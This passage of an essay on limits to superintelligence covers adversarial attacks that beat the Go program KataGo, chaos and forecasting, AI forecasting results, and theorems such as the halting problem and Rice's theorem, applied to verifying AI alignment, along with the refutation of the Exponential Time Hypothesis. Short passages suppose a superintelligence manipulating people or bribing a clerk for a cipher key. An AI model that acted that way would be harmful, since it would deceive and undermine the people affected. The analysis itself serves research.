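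The program exploited KataGo's tendency to treat stones connected in a ring as safe. It let KataGo form a ring around a small group of its own stones, then gradually surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't recognize the danger until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play.

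KataGo's developers then trained it on positions of this kind. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others, and newly trained attackers defeated all three. One attacker beat the retrained KataGo in 91% of games.

So a weaker player can beat a much stronger one, but the researchers needed unusual access to find out how. They had their program play a fixed copy of KataGo repeatedly, and could consult KataGo's evaluations during training. Pelrine would probably not have discovered the blind spot in a first game. People who hope to defeat a more capable AI this way would need a copy to practise on, and an opponent that learns from its losses more slowly than they do.

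### Why better measurements add so little

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of every object, and so could calculate the whole future. Heninger and Johnson argue that no superintelligence could do this in practice, however much computing power it had. Their main reason is that in a chaotic system, a small error in the starting measurements grows exponentially.

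Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. If the initial error is e, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches L, the forecast lasts for

T = 2 × log₂(L / e) days

Measurements a thousand times better make e a thousand times smaller, which adds 2 × log₂(1000), or about 20 days. Measurements a million times better would add only about 40 days.

In the real atmosphere, reducing the initial error extends forecasts by less than the formula above implies. Errors in small features such as thunderclouds double in hours or less, then spread to larger weather systems. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this could set a limit on forecasts that no reduction in the initial error would extend. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues, in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), estimated from simulations that reducing present errors tenfold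 would add up to five days, compared with 6.6 from the formula. Heninger and Johnson put the present limit at about ten days, after which simulations do worse than a guess from the location's historical climate.

They also consider whether chaos might limit attempts to manipulate people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but nobody knows how much this affects the whole brain. If it makes some human reactions unpredictable, even a superintelligence will find it harder to control a person precisely over the long term.

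But an agent often doesn't need a long forecast, because it can observe and correct. A driver who can't predict the gusts on a bridge can still keep the car in its lane. An AI that talks to someone every day may only need to predict the next conversation. Chaos is a more serious obstacle to a plan that has to work without adjustment. Some averages also remain predictable despite chaos, such as how much warmer July will be than January.

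### When evidence takes time

Better predictions may require new data, which an agent can't produce by thinking. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, asked how much an agent could improve its predictions by modifying itself. The paper models the agent with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after the agent has seen data D:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

The agent can make this calculation more accurate until it is perfect, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It can't improve P(H), its prior, by reasoning, because the prior is what it believes before it has any evidence. Beyond those limits it needs better data, which it has to get from its surroundings. Benthall concludes that self-modification alone will not produce an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which each improvement makes the next one easier, and that policy should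 concentrate on access to data.

Benthall's argument establishes that there are limits, but not that any system is near them. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past decade, better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by about a factor of three each year. Over ten years, that is a factor of about 59,000. An agent could therefore gain a great deal from better algorithms before reaching Benthall's limits. An agent that can also rent computers and run experiments is not limited to modifying itself. Benthall acknowledges that the argument isn't decisive.

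Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, calculates what intelligence is worth to an agent that has to test its ideas. The agent chooses hypotheses from a pool in which a fraction r are productive. Its intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β it picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random, so its chance of picking a productive one is

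π(β) = β + (1 − β) × r

If one agent has a β of 0.9, another has a β of 0.1, and half the hypotheses are productive, their chances are 0.95 and 0.55, and the smarter agent makes progress 1.7 times as fast. If one hypothesis in a hundred is productive, the chances are 0.901 and 0.109, and the smarter agent is 8.3 times as fast. The ratio never exceeds 0.9/0.1, or 9, however rare productive hypotheses become.

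Both agents also have to wait the same time for each test. In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed about 9.4 units of time to finish when tests were quick, as in software, and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long, as a laboratory experiment might.

These results depend heavily on how the model defines intelligence. The ceiling of 9 exists only because the weaker agent has some ability to choose. If its β were 0, a perfect chooser would be 1/r times as fast, and that ratio grows without limit as productive hypotheses become rarer. The model also assumes that intelligence affects only the choice of hypothesis. A clever scientist can test many hypotheses in one experiment, run several experiments at once, or find the answer in old data. A smarter agent might therefore need far fewer slow steps than Luuk's model allows, though it would still need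 some, such as waiting to observe a drug's side effects that take five years to appear.

Delays also matter when AI systems design their own successors. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that their abilities cannot grow towards infinity by a fixed date unless the time for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. A minimum time per round rules out that kind of growth but still allows very fast growth. For example, if each round takes a month and triples some measure of ability, that measure will rise more than 500,000-fold in a year.

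### How far above people the ceiling lies

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but says that people may be nowhere near them. His evidence includes the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest whose best participants, the superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. Most superforecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects. Ordinary forecasters were therefore well short of the limits, but the contest doesn't show whether the superforecasters had reached them.

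The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think that trained humans are already close to the limit of accuracy in forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes their prediction that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at this task. They believe that most of the remaining error comes from randomness in the events, which no forecaster can remove.

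During 2026, AI caught up with the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) compares a team of ten professional Metaculus forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The bots trailed by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026, and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot.

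The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who has worked with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he takes the opposite view, noting that in late August bots held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup.

Another comparison is harder to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, objects that the human forecasts are two years old and answer different questions from the AI forecasts. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time. It planned to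 collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

For some of the questions, the test also gives forecasters the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on events. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the 527 entrants did worse than the price they were given. None, including the superforecasters, did clearly better once the analysis allowed for the number of entrants. On these questions, a forecaster could therefore match the best humans and machines by copying the market.

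Humans and machines could have equal scores because both have reached a ceiling, or because the machines are on their way past humans. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the odds at about 70 to 30 in favour of further progress. On its scale, professional superforecasters score about 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster 100. It estimates, by analogy with past advances, that the best possible AI would score 56, 65 or 85.

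The highest estimate comes from chess. The post puts the engines' lead over top humans at 2.4 pawns and rounds this up to 3. Leela's result against Lenderman suggests that even 3 is too low for rapid games, since the engine won most of their games despite starting without a knight. But no one knows whether a one-pawn advantage in chess corresponds to any particular improvement in forecasting.

The same post illustrates the scores with an event that a market gives a 50% chance and that later happens. The best possible AI would on average have given it between 54% and 62%. Even the low end of that range could be worth a lot. Suppose a forecaster sorts such even-odds questions into two equal groups and correctly gives the events in one group a 64% chance and those in the other 36%. Of the events that happen, 64% come from the first group, so the average forecast for them is 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36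 × 0.36, or about 54%. Someone who bets on the first group at even odds can expect to gain 28% of each stake, about ten times a casino's advantage at roulette.

Such profits last only while others keep making mistakes. Astral Codex Ten describes a founder who said that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. He said it could not multiply the money by the same factor again, because it had already taken the easy money and others were competing for the rest.

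### An uneven lead

The present gap varies greatly by task. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Yet Genewein and colleagues report that in the same year AI produced a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones.

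Benchmark scores did not predict how well two models would do on Epoch's own work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. On Epoch's work, which was graded by hand, Astra averaged 65% and Fable averaged 17 points higher.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Differences in feedback probably explain much of it. A computer can check a proof, or run a program against its tests, as often as training requires, but it has no comparable way to check whether a research question was worth asking. Human experts depend on feedback too. Sotala cites research in which weather forecasters and chess masters developed real expertise while clinical psychologists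 and intelligence analysts did not, partly because forecasters and chess players soon find out whether they were right.

A large lead in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of a large lead in, say, diplomacy. But the smaller gaps may still grow. The forecasting bots caught up with professionals in about a year, largely on questions about world events, whose answers may take months to arrive.

Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that experts think AI is still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, before the end of the year. AI proved one of them, the Riemann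 hypothesis, in November.

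## Identifying limits proved for every agent

Some limits hold no matter how much smarter than us an agent is. A theorem about every algorithm covers even those that nobody has thought of yet. If a superintelligence runs on a computer, it is an algorithm, so the theorem applies to it. Making it smarter replaces it with another algorithm, which the theorem also covers.

Such a theorem constrains every agent that meets its conditions. So it's useful to check whether those conditions hold in the case at hand, and whether the theorem covers the task people are arguing about.

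### Matching pennies and the minimax theorem

In matching pennies, a person and a machine each show heads or tails at the same time. If they match, the person wins £1 from the machine, and otherwise the machine wins £1. People who choose by intuition fall into patterns. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a simple machine that found those patterns and beat his colleagues, so a superintelligence would presumably do better.

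The person can prevent this by tossing a fair coin. Whatever the machine shows, the coin matches it half the time, so the person's average winnings per round are

½ × (+1) + ½ × (−1) = 0

Knowing that the person is tossing a coin doesn't help the machine, which has no way to change the odds. Luck can still put either side ahead, and a gap of £10 after 100 rounds would be quite ordinary.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every game of this type has a similar guarantee. His minimax theorem applies when there are two players, one player's gain is the other's loss, and each has a finite number of strategies. If p and q are the probabilities with which the players choose their strategies, and A(p, q) is the first player's average payoff, then

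max over p of min over q of A(p, q) = min over q of max over p of A(p, q)

The number on both sides is the value of the game. The first player can guarantee at least that much on average, even against an opponent who knows p, and the opponent can prevent the first player from averaging more. In matching pennies the value is 0, because either player can guarantee an average of 0 by tossing a coin.

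The guarantee fails if the machine can predict the coin. If it predicts a fraction r of the tosses correctly, the person loses 2r − 1 pounds a round on average. František Bartoš and colleagues recorded 350,757 tosses, and in 50.8% of them the coin landed with the same side up as it started. A machine that could see the starting side would therefore win about 1.6 pence a round, and one that could film the thumb might win much more. The person can avoid this by tossing only after the machine has committed to a hidden choice.

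The value of a game may also be bad for the weaker player. If the person won £1 for a match but paid £3 for a mismatch, the best strategy would still be to toss a coin, and they would lose an average of £1 a round. The weaker player also needs to know a strategy that guarantees the value. Chess has a value, but nobody knows a strategy that guarantees it, so the theorem doesn't help someone play chess against a superintelligence.

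### The one-time pad

Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), asked how secure a coded message is against an enemy with unlimited time and manpower. He assumed that the enemy knows everything about the system except the key, and compared this with the assumption in game theory that the opponent finds out one's strategy. A system has perfect secrecy if, for every message M and every coded text E,

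P(M | E) = P(M)

An enemy who intercepts the coded text learns nothing from it about which message was sent.

The one-time pad sets a limit that holds for every eavesdropper. The sender and receiver share a key, a random string of letters as long as the message. The sender adds each letter of the key to the corresponding letter of the message, counting A as 0 and starting again after Z. With the key JJYS, the message HOLD becomes QXJV. An eavesdropper who tries all 456,976 four-letter keys will find HOLD, but also SELL, which the key YTYK turns into QXJV, and every other four-letter word. All the keys were equally likely, so the eavesdropper has learned nothing about which word the sender chose.

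Most ciphers reveal some information about the message. Shannon calculated that when a sender replaces each letter of the alphabet with another throughout an English message, about 30 letters of the encrypted text are generally enough to leave only one solution. Only the difficulty of finding that solution then protects the message, and a smarter enemy might find it faster.

Perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as there are possible messages. Any given coded text must be able to come from every possible message, and each key decodes that text into only one message, so each message needs a different key. The textbook *Cryptography* explains that the need to deliver a new key for every message has limited the commercial use of the one-time pad, though armed forces and diplomats have used it.

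Lecture notes from Boston University point out that the definition of perfect secrecy covers only a single message. If the sender uses the same key twice, the eavesdropper can subtract one coded text from the other, and the key cancels out:

(M₁ + K) − (M₂ + K) = M₁ − M₂

Ordinary language is regular enough that a skilled codebreaker can often recover both messages from the difference. Soviet agencies reused some of their pads in the 1940s, and American codebreakers read part of the traffic.

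The pad also fails if the key leaks. A superintelligence that cannot decode QXJV might bribe a clerk for the key, or discover that the key's "random" letters came from a program whose starting number it can guess. Even a secret key does not stop anyone from altering a message. An enemy who guesses that QXJV stands for HOLD can replace it with BNJD, which the receiver will decode as SELL.

### Questions that no program can always answer

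In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

If a program H could always correctly determine whether a given program stops on a given input, we could use it to write another program, D. Given the text of any program, D uses H to check whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input. D loops forever if H outputs that the program stops, and stops if H outputs that it runs forever. When we give D its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

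The argument assumes only that H is a program. A better programming language would make no difference because, as *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) explains, the usual definitions of computation all allow the same things to be computed, given unlimited time and memory. A quantum computer could answer some questions faster, but an ordinary computer could answer all the same questions with enough time and memory.

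An agent could escape these limits if it did something that no program can do. Genewein and colleagues call it a widely accepted conjecture that a computer could simulate every physical process. They also mention the physicist Roger Penrose's proposal that consciousness might involve physics that no computer can simulate.

The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states, so without new input it either stops within 2^M steps or returns to an earlier state and repeats itself for ever. A second computer can check which happens by simulating the first and counting its steps, which takes roughly twice as much memory. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, overstate the memory needed when they answer that checking one computer would take a much larger one,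 which would need a larger one still to check it. The real obstacle is time, because even for a machine with just 300 bits, the count could reach 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90.

A smarter agent could still settle many cases of the halting problem that we can't. For example, a program can search for positive whole numbers x, y, z and n, with n greater than 2, such that x^n + y^n = z^n, and stop if it finds any. For more than 300 years nobody knew whether such a search could succeed, until Andrew Wiles published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, which showed that the program will never stop. Turing's theorem rules out a single method that determines whether each possible program stops, but a clever enough agent may still find the answer for any particular program.

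Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends Turing's result to almost every question about what programs do. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no program can correctly tell, for every program it is given, whether that program behaves that way.

Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program answers 4 when someone asks it for 2 + 2. To find out whether a program p ever stops, we could write a new program that first runs p and then, if p finishes, answers 4 to everything. The new program answers 4 exactly when p stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem. The theorem applies only to behaviour, and it is still easy to answer a question about a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines.

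### What Gödel proved

Gödel's theorems concern formal systems, which have axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a computer to check any proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, they apply to any such system that is consistent and can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic. The system's language then contains statements that the system can neither prove nor disprove, and the system cannot prove its own consistency.

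The fact that no program can solve the halting problem gives a short proof of incompleteness for systems that prove only true statements. If such a system could settle every statement of the form "program p stops on input x", a computer could solve the halting problem by listing the system's proofs until it reached a proof of the statement or of its negation.

A statement that one formal system cannot prove can be proved in another, if only by adding it as an axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls it a misunderstanding to think, as people often do, that Gödel showed some truths can never be proved. A superintelligence might settle questions that today's standard axioms leave open, if it found new axioms and good reasons to accept them. But if it is a program and asserts only truths, then by the same argument as before, there are truths of arithmetic that it will never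 assert, however many axioms it adopts.

Some useful theories don't meet Gödel's conditions. The arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete, as are standard versions of Euclidean geometry and of the arithmetic of real numbers. In 1983 Jacob Schwartz and Micha Sharir used the result about real numbers to show that a computer can always work out whether a piano of a given shape can pass through a given set of rooms. Safety questions about a robot arm may be of this type.

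### Problems that provably take a long time

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem in 1965. It states that computers given substantially more time can solve some problems that they cannot solve with less.

For example, we can find out whether a program whose text is n bits long answers yes within 2^n steps, when given that text as input, by running it for that many steps. Suppose a shortcut always gave the right answer in 2^(n/2) steps. We could then write a program that applies the shortcut to whatever text it receives and gives the opposite answer. If necessary, we add blank lines to the program's text until n is large enough for it to finish within 2^n steps. When given its own text, the program answers yes if the shortcut predicts no, and no if the shortcut predicts yes. The shortcut is therefore wrong about this program, which contradicts our assumption,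 so no such shortcut exists.

Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein used the theorem in 1981 to show that any algorithm for playing perfect chess on an n × n board, with more pieces on larger boards, needs time that grows exponentially with n. Many better-known claims of difficulty have no such proof, including those that assume P and NP are different.

The theorem is about how the time grows as problems get larger. For a board of fixed size, an agent could in principle store the best move for every position in a table, so the theorem doesn't establish how hard it is to play perfectly on an ordinary board.

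### The bounds from physics

Limits on signals, energy and storage are physical laws rather than theorems, so they bind an agent only if physicists have the laws right.

No signal travels faster than light, which travels at about 300,000 kilometres a second. An AI on Earth that sends a question to Mars will wait at least six minutes for the reply, however fast it thinks. The same limit applies inside computers. Light travels only 10 centimetres during one cycle of a processor running at three billion cycles a second, so a signal cannot cross a larger machine within one cycle.

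Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information:

energy per bit ≥ kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each bit erased. A computer that counted to 2^300 and erased one bit at each step would need about 6 × 10⁶⁹ joules, while the Sun will give out about 10⁴⁴ joules in its lifetime. This energy limit depends on the computer erasing bits, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle carry out any calculation without erasing anything. Landauer's minimum wouldn't apply to such a computer, but the calculation would still take 2^300 steps.

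The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a region can hold. For a sphere of radius R that contains energy E,

information ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. A one-kilogram computer with a radius of 10 centimetres could hold at most about 3 × 10⁴² bits. A large disk drive today holds a few times 10¹⁴. Jacob Bekenstein argued for the bound from the physics of black holes, and no experiment has come anywhere near testing it.

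These limits are so high that an agent will usually meet some other obstacle first. Ord notes that even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.

### AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure

The limits above each concern one kind of task. In 2000, Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, an attempt to describe the best possible agent for all tasks at once. AIXI treats every computable environment as a possible description of the world, including how the world responds to the agent's actions and what rewards it gives. It initially assigns more probability to simpler environments, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule as it observes the world, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

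Shane Legg and Hutter later turned this into a measure of intelligence. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

No agent can score higher than AIXI, because AIXI by definition maximizes this sum. AIXI is therefore a formal upper bound on the intelligence of any agent, including a superintelligence. But the bound applies to an average over environments, and Genewein and colleagues note that a more specialised algorithm may do better on a particular set of tests.

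Even AIXI has to learn from observation. It begins without knowing which environment it is in, and after watching a fair coin for a long time it will give heads a probability of about one half, as other agents would. Its advantage is that it needs less data to learn what can be learned from observation.

Nobody can build AIXI, because finding the shortest program that produces a given output would require knowing which shorter programs never stop. This is the halting problem again. Programs can approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues report that the simplest versions need rapidly growing amounts of computing power to improve steadily.

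The score also depends on the choice of programming language, which the theory does not settle. A program's length varies with the language, so *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) defines AIXI's starting probabilities relative to one fixed universal machine, in effect one programming language. Suppose there are only two environments, with programs of 3 and 5 bits, so that their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second, while agent B earns 0.6 and 1.

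A's score: 0.9/8 + 0.2/32 ≈ 0.119

B's score: 0.6/8 + 1/32 ≈ 0.106

In a language where the program lengths are swapped, A scores about 0.053 and B about 0.144, so B is now the more intelligent.

The choice of universal language may matter for a very long time. The usual reply is that it doesn't matter in the long run, because any universal language can run programs from any other with an interpreter of fixed length. But an interpreter of 1,000 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2^1000. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that with a badly chosen prior, AIXI may never come to act optimally. In an example from Jan Leike and Hutter, the prior gives high probability to worlds where any departure from a fixed routine leads to zero reward forever. AIXI then keeps to the routine, so it never finds out that the belief is false.

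### How people misuse true theorems

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list more than forty impossibility results that bear on AI and mark which have proofs. Some proofs need strong conditions, such as "perfect information and infinite speed". They found that certain theorems are too specific or make hidden assumptions that limit where they apply. Even a theorem with modest conditions can fail to support a conclusion people draw from it.

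People often cite Rice's theorem for more than it proves. It rules out any single method that works for all programs, but not a proof about a particular program. Yampolskiy cites it to support the claim that AI is unpredictable, and quotes Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian on the limits to verifying that "a particular piece of code" will always have desirable properties without running it. Yet programmers have written many proofs about particular programs. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires.

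Rice's theorem also allows a checker that sometimes answers "I can't tell". A laboratory could refuse to run any program that its checker couldn't prove safe. It would reject some safe programs, but it would never run an unsafe one because the checker made a mistake.

Melo and colleagues accept that no method can establish whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, and recommend building AIs for which a proof is possible. In one of their designs, a separate program checks each of the AI's outputs, and the system replaces any that fail with a harmless default. As long as the AI and the checking program always finish running, every output of the system will pass the check. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the check. That problem is serious, but it is different from the one Rice's theorem describes.

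*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the more ambitious claim that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. The paper accepts that exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe. It reaches its conclusion by applying Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite themselves.

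That conclusion is too strong. A medical AI could be able to rewrite everything except a final step that blocks any dose above 10 milligrams. Its behaviour may change every day, but a short proof shows that no later version will recommend 11 milligrams. Gumbau Mezquita would count the protected step as a loss of generality, since the system can no longer make every possible change. But the system has lost only the freedom to recommend an overdose, and it could still learn any amount of medicine.

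*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the work of Gödel and Turing that perfect alignment is mathematically unattainable. But many aligned systems could exist even if no general method can recognise them, just as most everyday programs stop even though no general method can decide, for every program, whether it stops. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) doubts that Rice's theorem applies to every trait of interest. Using a different formalism, he found that the theorem cannot in general settle whether traits such as being contained or moral are decidable.

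The no-free-lunch theorems lead to a different mistake. David Wolpert proved that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. For example, suppose a lamp is either on or off on each of three evenings, and all eight possible sequences are equally likely. If the lamp was on for the first two evenings, it will be on again on the third in half the cases, so predicting more of the same does no better than predicting a change.

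A limit that holds when every sequence is equally likely doesn't rule out an AI that is more intelligent in general than a person. If it did, it would also rule out a person who is more intelligent than a pigeon. When every sequence is equally likely, nobody can predict the future from the past, and our world isn't like that. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that some algorithms do have an advantage once the problems have more structure. AIXI assumes structure by preferring simple environments, and without some assumption of that kind it would do no better than guessing.

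Hardness results usually concern exact answers in the worst case, but an agent rarely needs a perfect answer, as the chess engines show. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the shortest route through a set of cities. But in 1976 Nicos Christofides found a fast method whose route is never more than 50% longer than the shortest, provided that a detour through another city is never shorter than going direct. In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found the shortest route through one set of 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest. For some other problems, even a rough approximation is hard in the worst case.

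### What the known limits leave open

Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, collect many of the results above in a table of limits on superintelligence. The table here adds a last column showing what supports each entry.

| Limit | Examples in the table | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light, Landauer's principle, the Bekenstein bound, and Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation | Physical law |
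| Real time | Experiments on organisms, economies or the weather that no simulation can replace | Depends on how good simulations become |
| Physical manipulation | Arrangements of matter that finite space and energy do not allow; the time and resources that building takes | Physical law, and the technology available |
| Ignorance | Incomplete knowledge and measurements of finite precision | Depends on what the agent can observe |
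| Complexity theory | The differences between classes of problems such as P, NP and PSPACE | Mostly conjecture, with some theorems |
| Logic | Gödel's incompleteness and the halting problem | Theorem |

Genewein and colleagues admit that these limits "do not easily allow for making predictions" about whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular feat. Their examples are "curing" ageing, simulating full human brains, and restoring the pre-industrial climate and biodiversity.

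A proven limit settles whether a feat is possible when the feat is described in the same terms as the limit. No agent will write a program that solves the halting problem or, if physicists are right, send a signal faster than light. But nobody knows how to translate "curing ageing" into a statement about bits or signals. Some bowhead whales live for more than 200 years, so physics allows a large mammal to outlive us by a century. That doesn't tell us whether any treatment could do the same for a person.

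If a brain simulation had to erase 10¹⁵ bits a second, Landauer's principle would require about three millionths of a watt, far less than the 20 watts a brain uses. The principle is therefore no obstacle at that rate. But this rough calculation leaves out the harder problem of measuring a brain in enough detail to simulate it.

Biodiversity is the example that a known limit comes closest to settling. If nothing that depends on an extinct species' genome has survived, no agent can work out what the genome was, for much the same reason that no agent can read a message encrypted with a one-time pad without the key. An agent might still design an animal that looked and behaved like the lost one.

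## Treating conjectured limits as provisional: the Exponential Time Hypothesis and other cases

The time hierarchy theorem proves that some problems take exponential time, but for most of the hard problems people care about, computer scientists have only conjectures. In October 2026, AI models refuted one of the most widely used, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is close to what an argument from a cognitive gap would lead us to expect.

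### 3-SAT and the hypothesis

Suppose a host is choosing dinner guests and has a list of rules such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carla". Each rule has three parts, and a guest list satisfies the rule if it meets at least one of those parts. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any guest list satisfies every rule. The n possible guests are called variables, each true (invited) or false (left out), and the rules are called clauses.

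The host could try all 2^n guest lists. With 30 possible guests that is about a billion, and each further guest doubles the number. Going through the rules is quicker, because only seven of the eight ways to treat the three people in a rule satisfy it. The host then needs to try at most 7^(n/3), or about 1.91^n, combinations. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes a 1985 algorithm that takes about 1.62^n steps. In 2019 Thomas Hansen and colleagues reached about 1.307^n steps with an algorithm that makes random choices.

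Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that such improvements have a limit. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Since 2^(cn) = (2^c)^n, researchers might reduce the base from 1.307 to 1.2 or 1.1, but if ETH is true, they can never reduce it below 2^c, which is greater than 1.

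Other researchers used the hypothesis to argue that many more problems are hard. If a fast algorithm for some problem would also give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, then ETH implies that the problem has no fast algorithm. For example, ETH implied that finding the largest group of people who all know each other takes exponential time. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of such results at "hundreds if not thousands".

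### How the hypothesis fell

OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, with a computer-checked proof, and Anthropic then released its own. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm also counts the solutions. For 3-SAT, both algorithms take time

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

where O allows for a constant factor in the exponent. The exponent is n multiplied by log log n / √log n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. For any c, however small, the exponent therefore eventually falls below cn, which contradicts ETH.

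Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, sets out how Anthropic's version works. Roughly, it divides the formula into K parts, each with a table of the settings that satisfy its clauses. Where two parts share a variable, they must give it the same value. For a single pair of bits x and y, the expression

1 − x − y + 2xy

equals 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. It replaces one test with a sum of simple terms, some of them negative. The algorithm uses more elaborate identities of this sort to replace many tests at once, chosen so that each term is cheap to calculate. It then merges groups of parts and repeats the procedure on the smaller problem.

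Each extra level of merging squares the number of parts the algorithm can handle and multiplies the exponent by about 1/√2. Starting from two parts, j levels give K = 2^(2^j) parts, so log K = 2^j. These levels multiply the exponent by about (1/√2)^j, which is 1/√(log K). K grows with the formula, which produces the √(log n) in the running time. The log log n comes from an earlier step that breaks up formulas with too many clauses.

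Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali wrote simpler proofs within days. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof they describe as elementary and self-contained. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes them as saying that they used ChatGPT extensively but that the main ideas were their own. People had failed to find such an algorithm for 27 years, but they could understand one soon after seeing it. This is the weak form of cognitive uncontainability, and the case doesn't support the idea that AI reasons in ways people can't follow.

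### How large a formula would have to be

The running time describes what happens as n grows without limit. We can illustrate it for a formula of a given size by setting the hidden constant to 1 and using logarithms to base 2.

| Variables, n | log log n / √log n | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2^16 | 4/4 = 1 | 2^n |
| 2^64 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 1.68^n |
| 2^256 | 8/16 = 0.5 | 1.41^n |
| 2^1024 | 10/32 ≈ 0.31 | 1.24^n |

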